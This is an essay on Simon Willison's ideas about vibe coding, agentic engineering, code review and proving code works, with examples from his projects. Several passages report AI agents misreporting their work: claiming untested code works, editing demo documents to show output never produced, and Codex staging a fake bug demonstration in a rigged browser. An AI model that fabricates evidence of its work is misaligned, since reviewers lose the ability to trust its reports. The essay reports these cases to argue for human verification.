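# Simon Willison on vibe coding and responsible AI-assisted programming

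## What vibe coding means and when Willison thinks it is acceptable

Simon Willison is a programmer with about thirty years of experience. He co-created Django, a Python framework for building websites, and wrote Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data. He blogs about his experiments with AI models, often including the exact instructions he gave them. Since March 2025 he has also argued there for a narrow meaning of the term "vibe coding".

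A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It produces new text in response to what a person types. Its training text includes a lot of source code, the written instructions that make up software, so a person can describe a program in English and get back code for it. In the simplest case, the person copies that code from a chat window, runs it, and tells the model what went wrong. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, automates these steps by writing code, running it, and revising it in response to error messages until it reaches a goal. Either way, a person can get working software without reading any of its code.

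Andrej Karpathy, a founding engineer at OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, and dictating to it so that he barely touched the keyboard. He accepted every change the model proposed and no longer read the diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. When he got error messages, he pasted them in without comment, which usually fixed the errors. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily understand. He described this approach as "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

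Willison dates Karpathy's post to 6 February, but it appeared four days earlier. In *Word*, O'Toole (2025) copied the full text to the American Dialect Society's mailing list with its timestamp, 6:17 PM on 2 February. The error probably comes from Willison's blog, where Willison (2025) quoted the post on the 6th. In an anniversary message reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy called the post a "throwaway tweet" that he had fired off without thinking.

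### The definition and the golden rule

By 19 March people were applying the term "vibe coding" to any code that a model had helped to write. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) responded by defining it as building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes". If a person has reviewed the model's code, tested it thoroughly and can explain to someone else how it works, he considers that software development, regardless of who or what typed the code.

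The definition depends on what the person did, not on the tool or the quality of the result. Vibe-coded software could become ordinary software if somebody later read and tested the code. For production-quality work, Willison's self-described golden rule was not to commit code to a repository (add it to a project's permanent record) unless he could explain exactly what it does to somebody else. In his account, writing code that runs is only part of a developer's job. Other people have to be able to understand the code and build on it. The developer also has to weigh security, speed, accessibility and cost against one another, and someone who doesn't read the code skips most of those decisions.

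Willison objected to calling all AI-assisted programming "vibe coding" for two reasons. It dilutes the term, and it gives a false impression of what careful work with a model can achieve, because readers who associate the term with Karpathy's unread diffs will assume that nobody checked the code. He also did not want "vibe coding" to become a pejorative for irresponsible programming, because he liked vibe coding.

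The professional practice that Willison distinguishes from vibe coding had no agreed name in March 2025, but he now calls it agentic engineering. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, reported that the two had started to converge in his own work.

### The dispute over the word

On 23 March 2025, Willison complained that he was losing the fight to preserve the definition of "vibe coding". He had just learned the software writer Martin Fowler's term "semantic diffusion", which describes how a well-defined term loses its meaning as it spreads to people who never read the definition. Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding", had replied to Willison's March essay the day it was published. He thought definitions would take time to settle. He used the term for the times he felt like the dog in a popular animation, wagging its tail over a car engine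 with no idea what it is doing. More often, he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. He was describing a range of behaviour with vibe coding at its far end, which is softer than the yes-or-no test Willison drew from his original post.

The dispute peaked on 1 May, when Willison (2025) criticised two forthcoming books in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what “vibe coding” means*. The subtitle of Gene Kim and Steve Yegge's *Vibe Coding* promised to teach "production-grade software", while Addy Osmani's *Vibe Coding: The Future of Programming* was for professional engineers adding AI to their work. Willison argued that both books covered the kind of programming that the term excludes. He wanted a book that taught people who are not developers, and don't want to be, how to solve their own problems with vibe coding without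 running into problems with security, privacy or runaway bills, but such a book would now need another title. In the same post, he conceded that he had lost the argument over the term's meaning.

Later that day he tested the broad meaning by asking whether it covered an editor completing a single line, a three-line function pasted from ChatGPT, or code from a programmers' forum that turns out to be AI-written. He found no clear boundary, and this meaning seems to me too broad for anyone who wants to know whether a person checked the code.

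People do use "vibe coding" in the broad sense, and dictionaries record usage. Collins made it the Word of the Year for 2025. *'Vibe coding' named Word of the Year by Collins Dictionary* (Mouriquand, 2025) reports that Collins defined it as using AI, prompted in natural language, "to assist with the writing of computer code". By that definition, an engineer who checks every line of a model's draft is vibe coding. Collins was interested in programming becoming accessible, which has little to do with whether anyone reads the code. The publisher of Kim and Yegge's *Vibe Coding* makes a similar case to professionals on its page for the book, saying that programmers can describe what they want and stop toiling over syntax. Kim and Yegge kept their title, and the book won a gold medal at the 2026 Axiom Book Awards.

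Other dictionaries define the term more as Willison does. Merriam-Webster's *vibe coding* (2025), published the month after Karpathy's post, describes it as done "in a somewhat careless fashion, with AI assistance", and warns that the meaning of such a new word may well change. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) falls between the broad meaning and Willison's. Its vibe coder attends to the program's purpose and leaves aside "the details of the code itself". Some uses that seem broad also fit Willison's definition. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whom O'Toole quotes, described vibe coding in February 2025 as a way for nontechnical hobbyists to build apps by typing prompts. Roose's projects count under both meanings because he can't write Python and so could hardly review it.

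The narrow definition has held up better than Willison expected in May 2025, though mainly among people who program. Osmani's book was published as *Beyond Vibe Coding*, and in a September 2025 note in *104 posts tagged “vibe-coding”*, Willison welcomed the new title and admitted that making an example of the two books had been "a bit mean". The following February, in *Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) called the absence of review the defining characteristic of vibe coding. A December 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *Vibe coding* describes the developer as neither reviewing nor editing the code. In September 2026, Rick Brewster, who wrote the image editor Paint.NET, called 180,000 lines of Claude's work "vibe coded" and explained that he meant nobody had thoroughly reviewed them.

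However, Osmani also complained that people were using the term for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow. Willison had declared the narrow sense "pretty well established" four months earlier, probably generalising from how people he knows use the term. In the same sentence, which Conffab's *Vibe engineering* (2025) quotes, he described vibe coding as the "fast, loose and irresponsible" way to build software, although in March he had hoped to prevent that association.

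### Why Willison defends it

Willison's main reason is that everyone deserves to be able to automate the tedious parts of their life, and most people will never learn to program. Roose, for example, made one tool to check whether a piece of furniture will fit in the trunk of a car and another to suggest a school lunch from the contents of a fridge. No company would bother to sell software that specific. Vibe coding also makes the initial learning curve less steep, which Willison regards as one of the biggest barriers to programming, and some beginners will get hooked and go on to learn it properly.

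Not everyone wants to vibe code. After five months, the journalist Matthew Yglesias decided he wanted professionally managed software companies to use AI to make better and cheaper products and sell them to him instead. Somebody has to maintain homemade software, and he would rather pay than do it himself. That is a fair point about how many people will take up vibe coding, but it doesn't weaken the case for letting them do it.

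The other defence is for experts. Knowing what a model can and can't do is a matter of intuition, in Willison's view, and the quickest way to build it is to hand over whole projects and see what comes back. He reported learning a great deal from the more than 80 vibe-coded experiments he had published by March 2025. (In the heat of the May post he wrote that vibe coding is not for software engineers at all. His own practice before and since says otherwise.)

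### When a project may be vibe coded

The March essay gives beginners a set of tests for deciding when vibe coding is acceptable, which Willison assumed experienced engineers would find obvious. The first is whether a bug or security hole in the code could cause somebody to lose money or reputation, or suffer something worse. This matters more when other people will use the software.

Willison also advises that anyone whose code involves secrets, meaning anything that works like a password, needs to understand how the code works. In effect, the parts that handle secrets should not be vibe coded. The most common secret is an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the account it is acting for. If someone carelessly puts a key in a web page, any visitor can copy it.

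Willison also advises caution with private data, which he defines as anything a person wouldn't show while sharing their screen. He accepts tools into which people paste their own private information only if they are very sure how it might leave their machine. The July 2025 leak at Tea, a dating-safety app, shows how much can be exposed. Intruders accessed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents. Commentators blamed vibe coding. Willison shared the general worry but pointed out that the faulty code was written before February 2024, too early for anyone to have vibe coded such a system.

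The remaining tests concern the load on other people's services and the cost to the builder. A program that sends requests to an outside service adds to that service's load and costs. If the service charges by use, a mistake can be expensive. Willison had seen stories of people who connected a vibe-coded feature to a service with no billing limit and ran up bills of thousands of dollars.

A person who can't read code will struggle to apply these tests, such as checking whether a program exposes a key or sends data somewhere. Willison suggests asking someone more experienced before sharing anything, but that only helps people who know someone like that. His better answer is a sandbox, which limits what a program can do however badly the model wrote it. His example in 2025 was Claude Artifacts, a feature of Anthropic's chatbot that runs generated programs inside a locked-down frame in the browser.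 The programs could load only approved libraries and could not contact other sites. These restrictions address most of the list without the beginner having to judge the code. They also rule out a lot of useful software, since a program in that frame could not fetch data from an outside service.

Fifteen months later he set out what he wants from a sandbox for his own applications. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, asks for control over which files the code can touch and over all its network connections, plus limits on memory and processor time so that a runaway loop can't take down the machine. He then had a coding agent build one. The result rests on WebAssembly, a format for programs that web browsers already run in isolation. He subjected it to many tests and challenged a GPT-5.5 model to break out, which it failed to do. He still recommends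 it only to people willing to take a significant risk. If nobody has properly checked the walls, the sandbox can't do much for the unread code inside. (He calls this project "vibe-coded" even though he read the 78 lines of C at its core, so he too uses the word loosely at times.)

### Three projects from 2026

Tree Appreciator, a spot-the-difference game with two computer-generated trees, is an easy case because the stakes are low. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) describes getting it from a single prompt with no follow-up. He counts it among four games that he vibe coded in the "classic sense", without looking at the code at all. Strangers can play it, but it runs entirely in the player's browser and doesn't need anyone's password or private data, and the worst a bug is likely to do is spoil a round.

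The Bluesky reply-bot checker takes more thought to assess. Automated accounts had begun to plague Willison with mindless replies on Bluesky, so he had Claude Opus 5.5 vibe code a page that checks any profile for signs of a bot. According to Willison's notes in *104 posts tagged “vibe-coding”*, these include replies within seconds of other posts from the same account, a history of replying to bigger accounts while posting nothing original, and a lot of question marks. Willison (2025) had noted while building an earlier tool that a plain web page can query Bluesky without logging in, so the checker has no key to leak. Access is also free, so the checker can't run up charges. Each check does put some load on Bluesky, and a bug that repeated requests could add much more.

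The first test raises the main concern, because a wrong result labels a real person a bot, and Willison lists damage to reputation among the harms. An enthusiastic human who replies fast and asks questions would show several of the signs. The tool seems acceptable as a prompt to look at an account, but much less so as a way to block or report people automatically. Reading the code would not fully solve this problem, because the signs could mislead even if the program counted them perfectly.

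pwasm is an engine for running WebAssembly programs, written entirely in Python. Posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw, Willison explained in January 2026 that he had given Claude Code the official WebAssembly specification and its conformance tests, and had it work to pass as many as possible. He found the result slow and "not really useful yet". Willison (2026), in *pwasm 0.1a0*, released it on 10 January. That autumn he turned Opus 5.5 loose on it, and 42 commits later it handled almost all of the specification. His verdict was still that he "wouldn't trust this thing at all".

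Even so, pwasm is acceptable as an experiment. It needs no secrets and runs up no bills, and its alpha version number is a warning to anyone who might install it. The same code would become unacceptable if somebody relied on it. People use WebAssembly engines to contain code they don't trust, and a conformance suite mostly checks that programs give the right answers, which is weak evidence that a hostile program couldn't get out.

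Willison's collection had 80-odd experiments in March 2025. He put it at 124 tools in September 2025 and 244 in November 2026. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since the September figure included tools made with "AI-assisted development" as well as vibe coding. He agrees that many are trivial, but he uses others all the time, such as the page that resizes every image for his blog.

The March tests don't cover maintenance, which may be where harmless projects most often go wrong. The programmer Steve Krouse, whom Willison quotes, argues that unread code is fine for prototypes because it becomes a burden only when somebody has to maintain it. Krouse's worst case is a non-programmer with a large project they intend to keep. They can only ask the AI to fix it, which he compares to paying off one credit card with another. Expert programmers can run into trouble too. In February 2026 Willison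 wrote that he had lost any firm mental model of some of his own projects, which made each new feature harder to reason about until he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. The autumn work on pwasm is some evidence that AI can maintain such code, since a newer model greatly improved code that its owner had left alone since January. But pwasm came with an official specification and a ready-made set of tests, which hardly any home-made apps have.

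## How to build production software with coding agents

### From "vibe engineering" to "agentic engineering"

By autumn 2025 Willison was hearing from experienced engineers who ran several coding agents at once on production software, meaning software that other people depend on. He had started doing it himself and found it effective but exhausting. In his October post *Vibe engineering*, he pointed to a "terminology gap" because there was no term for professionals who use language models to work faster and still take responsibility for the result. He had already tried to popularise "AI-assisted programming", with "approximately zero success".

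Willison proposed the term "vibe engineering" while admitting that it was probably a stupid name. Many developers used "vibe coding" dismissively, and he wanted to reclaim "vibes" for something constructive. He also found the contradiction between the two words mischievous and hoped it would make the term stick. He normally dislikes the distinction between coders and engineers because it suggests gatekeeping, but here he wanted some, to signal that this work is harder than vibe coding.

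Willison kept the name for less than five months. On 23 February 2026 he added a note to the post saying that "agentic engineering" seemed to be becoming the preferred term, and he soon announced the first two chapters of a guide called *Agentic Engineering Patterns*.

Karpathy adopted the term "agentic engineering" before Willison did. He proposed it as the successor to "vibe coding" in his anniversary message of 4 February, arguing that programmers now rarely write code directly and mostly direct and oversee agents that do. TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* reproduces the start of the message. Gutowska's *What is agentic engineering?* (2026), written for IBM, credits him with coining the term, but Osmani published an essay under that name on the same day as Karpathy's message, so it is hard to say who used it first. Willison credited both terms to Karpathy's "ear for fresh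 terminology".

### The twelve practices in working order

Willison's October post lists twelve practices that help when working with agents. Most are old habits of good software teams, and he considers almost all of them characteristics of senior engineers. He gives them in no particular order, but they roughly match the stages of a project.

Any problem has dozens of possible solutions, so before the agent starts, someone has to research which ones are good and show that the chosen approach can work. The engineer then writes a high-level plan and revises it with the agent before asking for code. Good documentation helps because a model can only consider part of a large project at once, and it can use descriptions of the other parts instead of reading their code. The engineer also has to decide which tasks to give the agent, and the answer changes with each new model. Estimating how long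 the work will take has become harder because some tasks that used to be slow are now quick.

The programmer Lalit Maganti had wanted better developer tools for SQLite, a widely used database engine, for eight years and built them in three months with AI. Maganti didn't settle the design first, and Willison (2026), in *64 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, quotes Maganti's account of spending weeks following the AI into designs that "felt productive in the moment but collapsed under scrutiny". Maganti threw away the first prototype and made far more of the decisions personally the second time. Maganti's explanation is that design lacks the checkable right answer that code has, at least locally.

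While the agent works, the engineer's job resembles management. Agents need clear instructions, enough context and specific feedback, though the engineer doesn't have to worry about offending them. In November 2025, Willison asked Claude Code to copy selected changes from a test version of one of his libraries into its older stable line, running the tests after each change. Willison (2026) recalls in *237 posts tagged “sqlite-utils”* that he dropped two of the larger changes on the agent's advice because they would have added too much complexity. He still had to do "a bunch of manual work", and he left review comments for the agent to apply.

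Version control records every change to the code, so the engineer can undo an agent's mistake or trace when a bug first appeared. Automated tests catch changes that break an unrelated feature. Without them, an agent may also report that something works when it has never run it. Other automation formats the code, flags suspicious patterns and reruns the checks after every change. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, thinks production code written by Claude should meet a higher bar than human code, and warns that without such guardrails a team can end up with "a mess that is hard to maintain". Agents also copy a project's existing patterns, including bad ones. Willison (2026), in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, says they follow them "almost to a tee", so he starts most projects from a template containing one or two tests in the style he likes.

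Before release, the engineer manually tests the feature in a preview environment, a working copy that the public doesn't use, and includes unusual cases that the tests don't cover. If the team skips this step, users will be the first to try the feature. Then somebody reviews the code. Willison thinks people who are quick at code review will have a much better time with agents than people who would rather write the code themselves.

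Review can still take a lot of work. After an audit of Datasette with three AI models in September 2026, Willison and Alex Garcia spent almost a week on the security fixes. For most faults, one of them produced tests that exposed the problem and the other produced the fix, so both had looked at it.

### Cheap code and good code

The 2026 guide defines agentic engineering as developing software with the help of coding agents. That wording alone would include vibe coding with Claude Code, so Willison adds in *What is agentic engineering?* that unreviewed, prototype-quality code doesn't count.

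The guide's main economic claim is that writing code has become cheap. A few hundred lines of clean, tested code used to take most developers a day or more, so they learned to skip a test for a rare case, or to leave a clumsy function alone because tidying it would take another hour. Willison now advises developers to prompt an agent anyway whenever they feel a job isn't worth the time. At worst, they check ten minutes later and find that it wasn't worth the cost of running the model.

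Good code still takes a lot of work by comparison. For Willison, good code must work, and somebody must have confirmed that it does. It must also solve the right problem, handle errors sensibly, and stay simple enough for people and machines to change later. Agents can help with most of this, but he still sees a "substantial burden" on the developer.

Agents reduce the effort of writing code, which matters most for technical debt, the future work created by shortcuts taken now. Teams often leave a badly chosen name or two overlapping features in place because the fix, though simple, would touch dozens of files. In *AI should help us produce better code*, Willison gives such jobs to an agent in the background, then accepts the result, asks for changes or throws it away. He also has agents build quick prototypes to test a technology before committing to it. He recommends ending each project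 by adding what worked to the instructions for the next one, because models don't learn from past mistakes on their own.

Willison writes that "shipping worse code with agents is a choice." But Maganti kept postponing the main design decisions because the AI made restructuring so easy, and the code stayed confusing in the meantime. Easy restructuring probably works best when the developer already knows what the code should look like, as when fixing a bad name.

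### One release: sqlite-utils 4.0rc2

sqlite-utils is Willison's Python library and command-line tool for SQLite databases. A new first digit in its version number warns users that the update may break their existing code, so he tries to make such releases rare. He published the first test version of 4.0 in May 2025, then put off the stable release for over a year because of the many small design flaws he would have to track down first. By July 2026 he had a release candidate, a version that becomes final if nobody finds a serious fault.

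In *sqlite-utils 4.0rc2, mostly written by Claude Fable (for about $149.25)*, Willison (2026) describes the work on the second release candidate. From his phone, he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a "Final review before shipping a stable 4.0 release", with emphasis on anything that would be a breaking change if he fixed it later. Fable reported significant problems he had not encountered, five of which it classed as release blockers.

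The worst bug was in `delete_where()`, a method that deletes the rows matching a condition. Databases group changes into transactions, and a program has to commit a transaction to save its changes. This method never committed its transaction, and because the transaction stayed open, later changes were not saved either. Fable demonstrated this with a three-row table. It deleted one row, added another, created a second table and closed the connection. When it reopened the database, the deleted row was back, and the new row and the second table were gone.

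Unlike the fault he had stressed, this was one he could have fixed in a 4.0.1 update without breaking anyone's code. It was probably also an old one. Three weeks later, Willison fixed the same method in the previous stable line with *sqlite-utils 3.39.1* (2026).

Willison and Fable worked through the whole report over 37 prompts and 34 commits, which added 1,321 lines and removed 190 across 30 files. Each task could take the agent 10 to 15 minutes, so he went to a Fourth of July parade and checked in now and then to prompt the next step. He moved to his laptop for the final review and started with the documentation, which he finds a good way to understand what has changed.

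There Willison noticed a warning, written by Fable, that the library did not support connections using a newer Python setting called autocommit. He had never considered how the library would react to the setting, and he questioned whether a warning was enough. With the setting on, almost the entire test suite failed, and every write was silently lost when the connection closed. He had the model deal with this too, and the library now refuses such connections with an error.

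Within the main session, four separate agents did some of the reviewing. They checked the library's public interface, its handling of transactions, its system for changing database structures and the commits since the first candidate. These agents cost $7.91 of the $149.25 total, the main session cost $141.02, and a fifth agent, which counted the prompts, cost 32 cents. Willison was on a $200-a-month subscription, so the total is an estimate of what he would have paid at list prices. He thought he should have given more of the work to cheaper models.

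He then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to review everything since the previous candidate. He used to find having one model review another's work "somewhat absurd", but it had worked too often to ignore. GPT-5.5 found two faults. In one, the library rejected a command with an error after saving the command's changes. In the other, a program that added a row could lose it unless the program read every result the command returned. A fresh Fable session confirmed both by experiment, and Willison reviewed the fixes. The $149.25 seems to cover only the original session, not this last round or Willison's own time.

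The stable version came out two days later, after two more candidates. For the candidate he expected to be the last, Willison asked both models to review all the changes since version 3 and write small scripts to try the new features. Willison (2026) reports in *sqlite-utils 4.0, now with database schema migrations* that GPT-5.5 wrote five scripts and found nothing particularly interesting, while Fable wrote twelve and found four more release blockers and ten lesser issues. One bug turned the zip code 01234 into the number 1234 when a user imported a spreadsheet file into an existing table. He agreed with almost all the findings, and the fixes took another 16 commits. A clean report from one model is weak evidence that a release is ready, since each of these two had missed faults that the other found.

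More bugs turned up after the stable release. On 12 July, *sqlite-utils 4.1.1* (Willison, 2026) fixed a bug that could silently delete or change rows in other tables when a table they referred to was restructured. Claude had spotted it while answering a question in an ordinary chat. Version 4.2, released in August, crashed for some users because it relied on a package that the project had never listed as a requirement. Developers had the package installed anyway, which hid the mistake. Willison fixed it the same day in *sqlite-utils 4.2.1* (2026) and worked out a check that runs the tool without the developers' extra packages.

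Willison has "no doubt" that 4.0 is a much better release than he would have built without the models. The data-loss bug alone makes his claim easy to believe, though he has no version built without them for comparison.

### Whether the tools amplify expertise

Willison's October 2025 post also claims that "AI tools amplify existing expertise", so more skilled engineers get faster and better results. In *Lenny's Podcast* (2026), he says that typing out code is the only engineering skill that is fading, and that his other skills are why he can work so fast with agents. He has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software that is also good for other people to use.

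The best direct test among recent studies had mixed results. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. A quiz beforehand measured the students' web programming skill. After the task, they answered questions about their own code, then extended it without the agent.

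On the first task, skilled students did better than novices in the chatbot group, but in the agent group novices' code was as accurate as experts'. If agents amplified expertise, as Willison claims, the skilled students should have pulled further ahead. However, nearly everyone with an agent scored highly, which left little room for skill to make a difference. Skill still predicted how well students understood their code in both groups, though agent users understood theirs much less well overall. Skill did not predict how well agent users could extend their code, which is harder to reconcile with Willison's claim.

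The task was small, its requirements were explicit, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date. The task didn't require the skills Willison has in mind, which are deciding what is worth building and keeping it secure for years. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) notes that some earlier studies found larger productivity gains among less experienced developers, but that there was little evidence on how experience affects the use of agents in real projects.

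Experienced developers tend to work roughly as Willison recommends. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, found that experienced developers planned the work and supervised their agents closely, although they did not always read the code. These findings don't show that they gained more from agents than novices would have.

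"Amplify" therefore seems too strong for small, well-specified jobs, where an agent can make up for missing skill. The sqlite-utils release shows both effects. Willison's judgement turned a line of documentation into a fix, but Fable also found a serious bug he had missed despite working on the library since 2018.

### Shore's maintenance argument

The software consultant James Shore argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that faster coding can leave a team worse off, because all code needs bug fixes, cleanup and updates for as long as it exists. If a team doubles its output and each unit of code takes twice as much work to maintain, each month's code adds four times as much maintenance work as before. If the new code takes the same work per unit to maintain as the old, the added work still doubles. To keep it level, the team has to halve the maintenance work per unit.

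Shore puts this into a spreadsheet, assuming that a month of coding creates ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in each later year. Even without AI, his imaginary team spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years. He then introduces an agent after three years. If the agent doubles both output and the maintenance needed per unit of output, the team's productivity is back where it started within about five months and then falls below what it would have been without AI. If the agent doubles output but maintenance per unit stays the same, the gain lasts 19 months. If the team stops using the agent, it loses the extra speed but still has to maintain the extra code.

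Shore chose these numbers for illustration and calls the first case extreme. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested how agents affect maintenance in practice, using 1,377 programming tasks. They removed working functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. An agent then attempted a follow-up task on both the rewritten code and the human original. Both versions passed the same tests at the start, but agents usually completed fewer follow-up tasks on the agent-written code. The largest gap was 13 percentage points, and 4 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark showed no drop.

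Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference. Subtler changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more of it. The study measured success rates, not hours of work, so its results can't be used directly in Shore's arithmetic, but they give no sign of the large savings he says teams need. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026. Because no person reviewed or improved their code before the follow-up task, the study is a better test of vibe coding than of agentic engineering.

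Other work lends some support to Shore's view. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents meaningfully sped up only projects that were new to AI, but consistently raised complexity and the number of warnings from code-checking tools.

Willison quoted Shore's argument on his blog in May 2026 without replying to it, but his guide partly answers it. He writes there that agentic engineering should produce "more, better quality code", and that a team whose quality drops should find the cause and fix it. Using agents to reduce technical debt would lower the maintenance cost of the code a team already has.

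Shore also acknowledges that AI could speed up maintenance, even if the code is no easier to maintain. If agents double a team's output and halve the time each repair takes, the hours spent on maintenance stay the same. Willison's work on sqlite-utils suggests that this can happen, because he fixed in days design flaws he had put off for over a year. But he wrote the library and knew what he wanted from it, and a team that has stopped reading its code may take much longer to make repairs.

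## How to show that the code works, and who answers for it

Before a team starts maintaining an agent's code, somebody has to find out whether it works. On most projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which other people review before merging it into the shared code. By late 2025, Willison kept hearing of junior engineers who had a language model produce a huge pull request, never tested it, and expected colleagues or open-source maintainers to sort it out. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) calls this rude, a waste of other people's time and "a dereliction of duty as a software developer".

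Willison reasons that a model can now produce the code, so the developer's job is to deliver code that works, with proof. Someone who submits untested code leaves the proof to a reviewer who never agreed to provide it and is in a worse position to do so. Richard (2026), in *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*, writes that a reviewer who reads "fixed the layout on mobile" has to find the page, open both versions and resize the window to the same width, which the person who submitted the change has presumably already done. Richard says he spends most of his reviewing time on this.

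Willison's guide turns the complaint into a rule against submitting code you haven't reviewed yourself. *Anti-patterns* notes that the reviewers could have prompted an agent themselves, so a person who only passes on its output has added nothing. Willison also asks for small pull requests that explain the larger goal, and he thinks there is little excuse for big ones because agents can easily split up a change. The programmer McQuaid (2026) endorses the rule but makes an exception for coworkers. For something like a one-time script, he thinks it can be enough to explain how you tested it and why nobody needs to review it. The exception seems reasonable because coworkers can agree on what to skip, whereas a volunteer maintainer has made no such agreement with contributors.

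### Testing by hand and by machine

Willison considers two steps compulsory for proving that code works. The first is a manual test, in which the developer puts the software into a known starting state, uses the changed feature and checks that it does the right thing. Where possible, Willison does this with typed commands, which he can paste into the pull request along with their output. For changes that are harder to show in text, he recommends a screen recording. Once the ordinary case works, the developer tries unusual ones. The second step is an automated test that goes through the same sequence and is submitted with the change. It should fail if someone reverts the change.

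An invented example shows why that last condition matters. A small library's website lets staff download the catalogue as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. The title *Salt, Fat, Acid, Heat* spills across four columns, and an agent fixes this by putting quotation marks around every title. The programmer starts with an empty catalogue, adds that one book, downloads the file and sees the title in a single column. The programmer puts the commands and the file's contents in the pull request, then tries a title that contains quotation marks. This breaks the file again, and the agent has to fix that too.

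The automated test creates the same one-book catalogue, exports it and checks that the title is intact. The test fails without the fix. A test that used *Emma* couldn't show that the fix works, because that title has no comma and the test would pass either way.

Test-first development guards against useless tests of this kind. The agent writes the test before the fix and runs it to see it fail (the red phase), then works on the code until the test passes (the green phase). In *Red/green TDD*, Willison explains that models interpret "red/green TDD" (test-driven development) as shorthand for the whole procedure. He had been sceptical of writing tests first for his entire career, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built*, says he came round to it as a way to force agents to write only the code the problem needs. In another chapter of the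 guide, he writes that lack of time is no longer an excuse for having no tests, because an agent can get tests into working order in a few minutes.

Software can pass its tests and still be broken. In the library example, the test might call the new export code directly while the download button still runs an old copy. Every test would pass, but the staff would get a broken file. Clicking the button would expose the mistake at once. Willison says that almost every time he has skipped the manual check, he has quickly regretted it.

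Agents can do some of this manual testing too. In July 2026, an agent had written automated tests for an option Willison was adding to sqlite-utils. He then told it to try the option by hand and look for bugs, and it found two minor issues (Willison, 2026). When an agent finds a fault this way, Willison has it fix the problem with red/green development, so that the permanent tests cover that case (*Agentic manual testing*).

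### Demonstrations recorded by agents

Willison has built several tools that let agents record evidence that their code works. Showboat, which he released in February 2026, is a small command-line program for building demonstration documents. Its `note` command adds an explanation, `image` adds a picture, and `exec` runs a command and copies the command and its real output into the document. He designed `exec` to stop agents from recording an intended result in place of the actual one. A companion tool, Rodney, lets an agent operate the Chrome browser and take screenshots for the document.

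The safeguard is fairly easy to get around. A Showboat document is an ordinary text file, and Willison has seen agents edit it directly. When they do, the document may show output that was never produced.

In June, Willison added a command for recording video demos, which he describes in *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (Willison, 2026). The command takes a storyboard, which lists steps such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and records a browser carrying them out. GPT-5.5 wrote the storyboard for his example, which demonstrates a Datasette feature still in development. In the video, the browser adds three pasted rows to an existing table and then creates a new table from pasted data.

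An agent can also fake persuasive video evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug and then prove its answer on video. The recording showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something felt wrong, so Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. Showboat might not have helped, because a command run in a rigged environment still produces real output. Luu was using an early GPT-5 model, and its next answer was correct, so the exercise still saved a lot of time. But the episode is a good argument for Willison's habit of watching a feature run himself before he releases it. A reviewer who receives a recording needs to know that the submitter has also watched the feature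 run firsthand.

### Who should write the description

A pull request also includes a description, and agents now write many of these. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Kenton Varda, who banned AI-written descriptions from his team in July 2026. The descriptions listed details he could easily see in the code but left out the broader explanation he needed to understand it.

In November, Willison (2026) wrote in *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;* that agent-written pull request descriptions are accurate and comprehensive, but so long that he doesn't want to read them, even when he prompted the agent himself. He now opens with a short explanation, sometimes with a screenshot, and folds the agent's full text below it under a clickable heading such as "Claude Opus 5.5 Medium". In one such explanation, he wrote that a page displayed a single record as a one-row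 table, which for wide tables ran far off to the right and left most of the page blank.

He sometimes takes the opener from the agent's text instead of writing it himself, and he promises only that it reflects his judgement of what is worth the reader's time. Laravel's *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions*, published two months earlier by the company behind a popular web framework, goes further, arguing that developers should write the description themselves because doing so forces them to understand the change.

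Willison's method works well for the reader, but it is a weaker check on the author, who could pick out a good sentence without understanding the code behind it. The author also needs to check the folded text, because some reviewers will open it, and Willison's guide calls it rude to expect other people to read a description that the submitter hasn't read and validated.

### What accountability means here

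Willison's December essay ends with the maxim that a computer can never be held accountable, and he adds that accountability is the job of the human in the loop. The maxim is attributed to a page of IBM training material from 1979, which concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025) reports in *A computer can never be held accountable* that someone found the page among their father's work documents, apparently first shared it online in February 2017, and lost the original in a flood two years later. An IBM archivist searched the collection several times without finding it, though branch offices commonly produced material that never reached the archives. The attribution therefore rests largely on one person's account.

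Willison draws a different conclusion from the same premise as the IBM page, which bars the computer from making the decision. He lets an agent write nearly all of the code and holds the person who submits it responsible.

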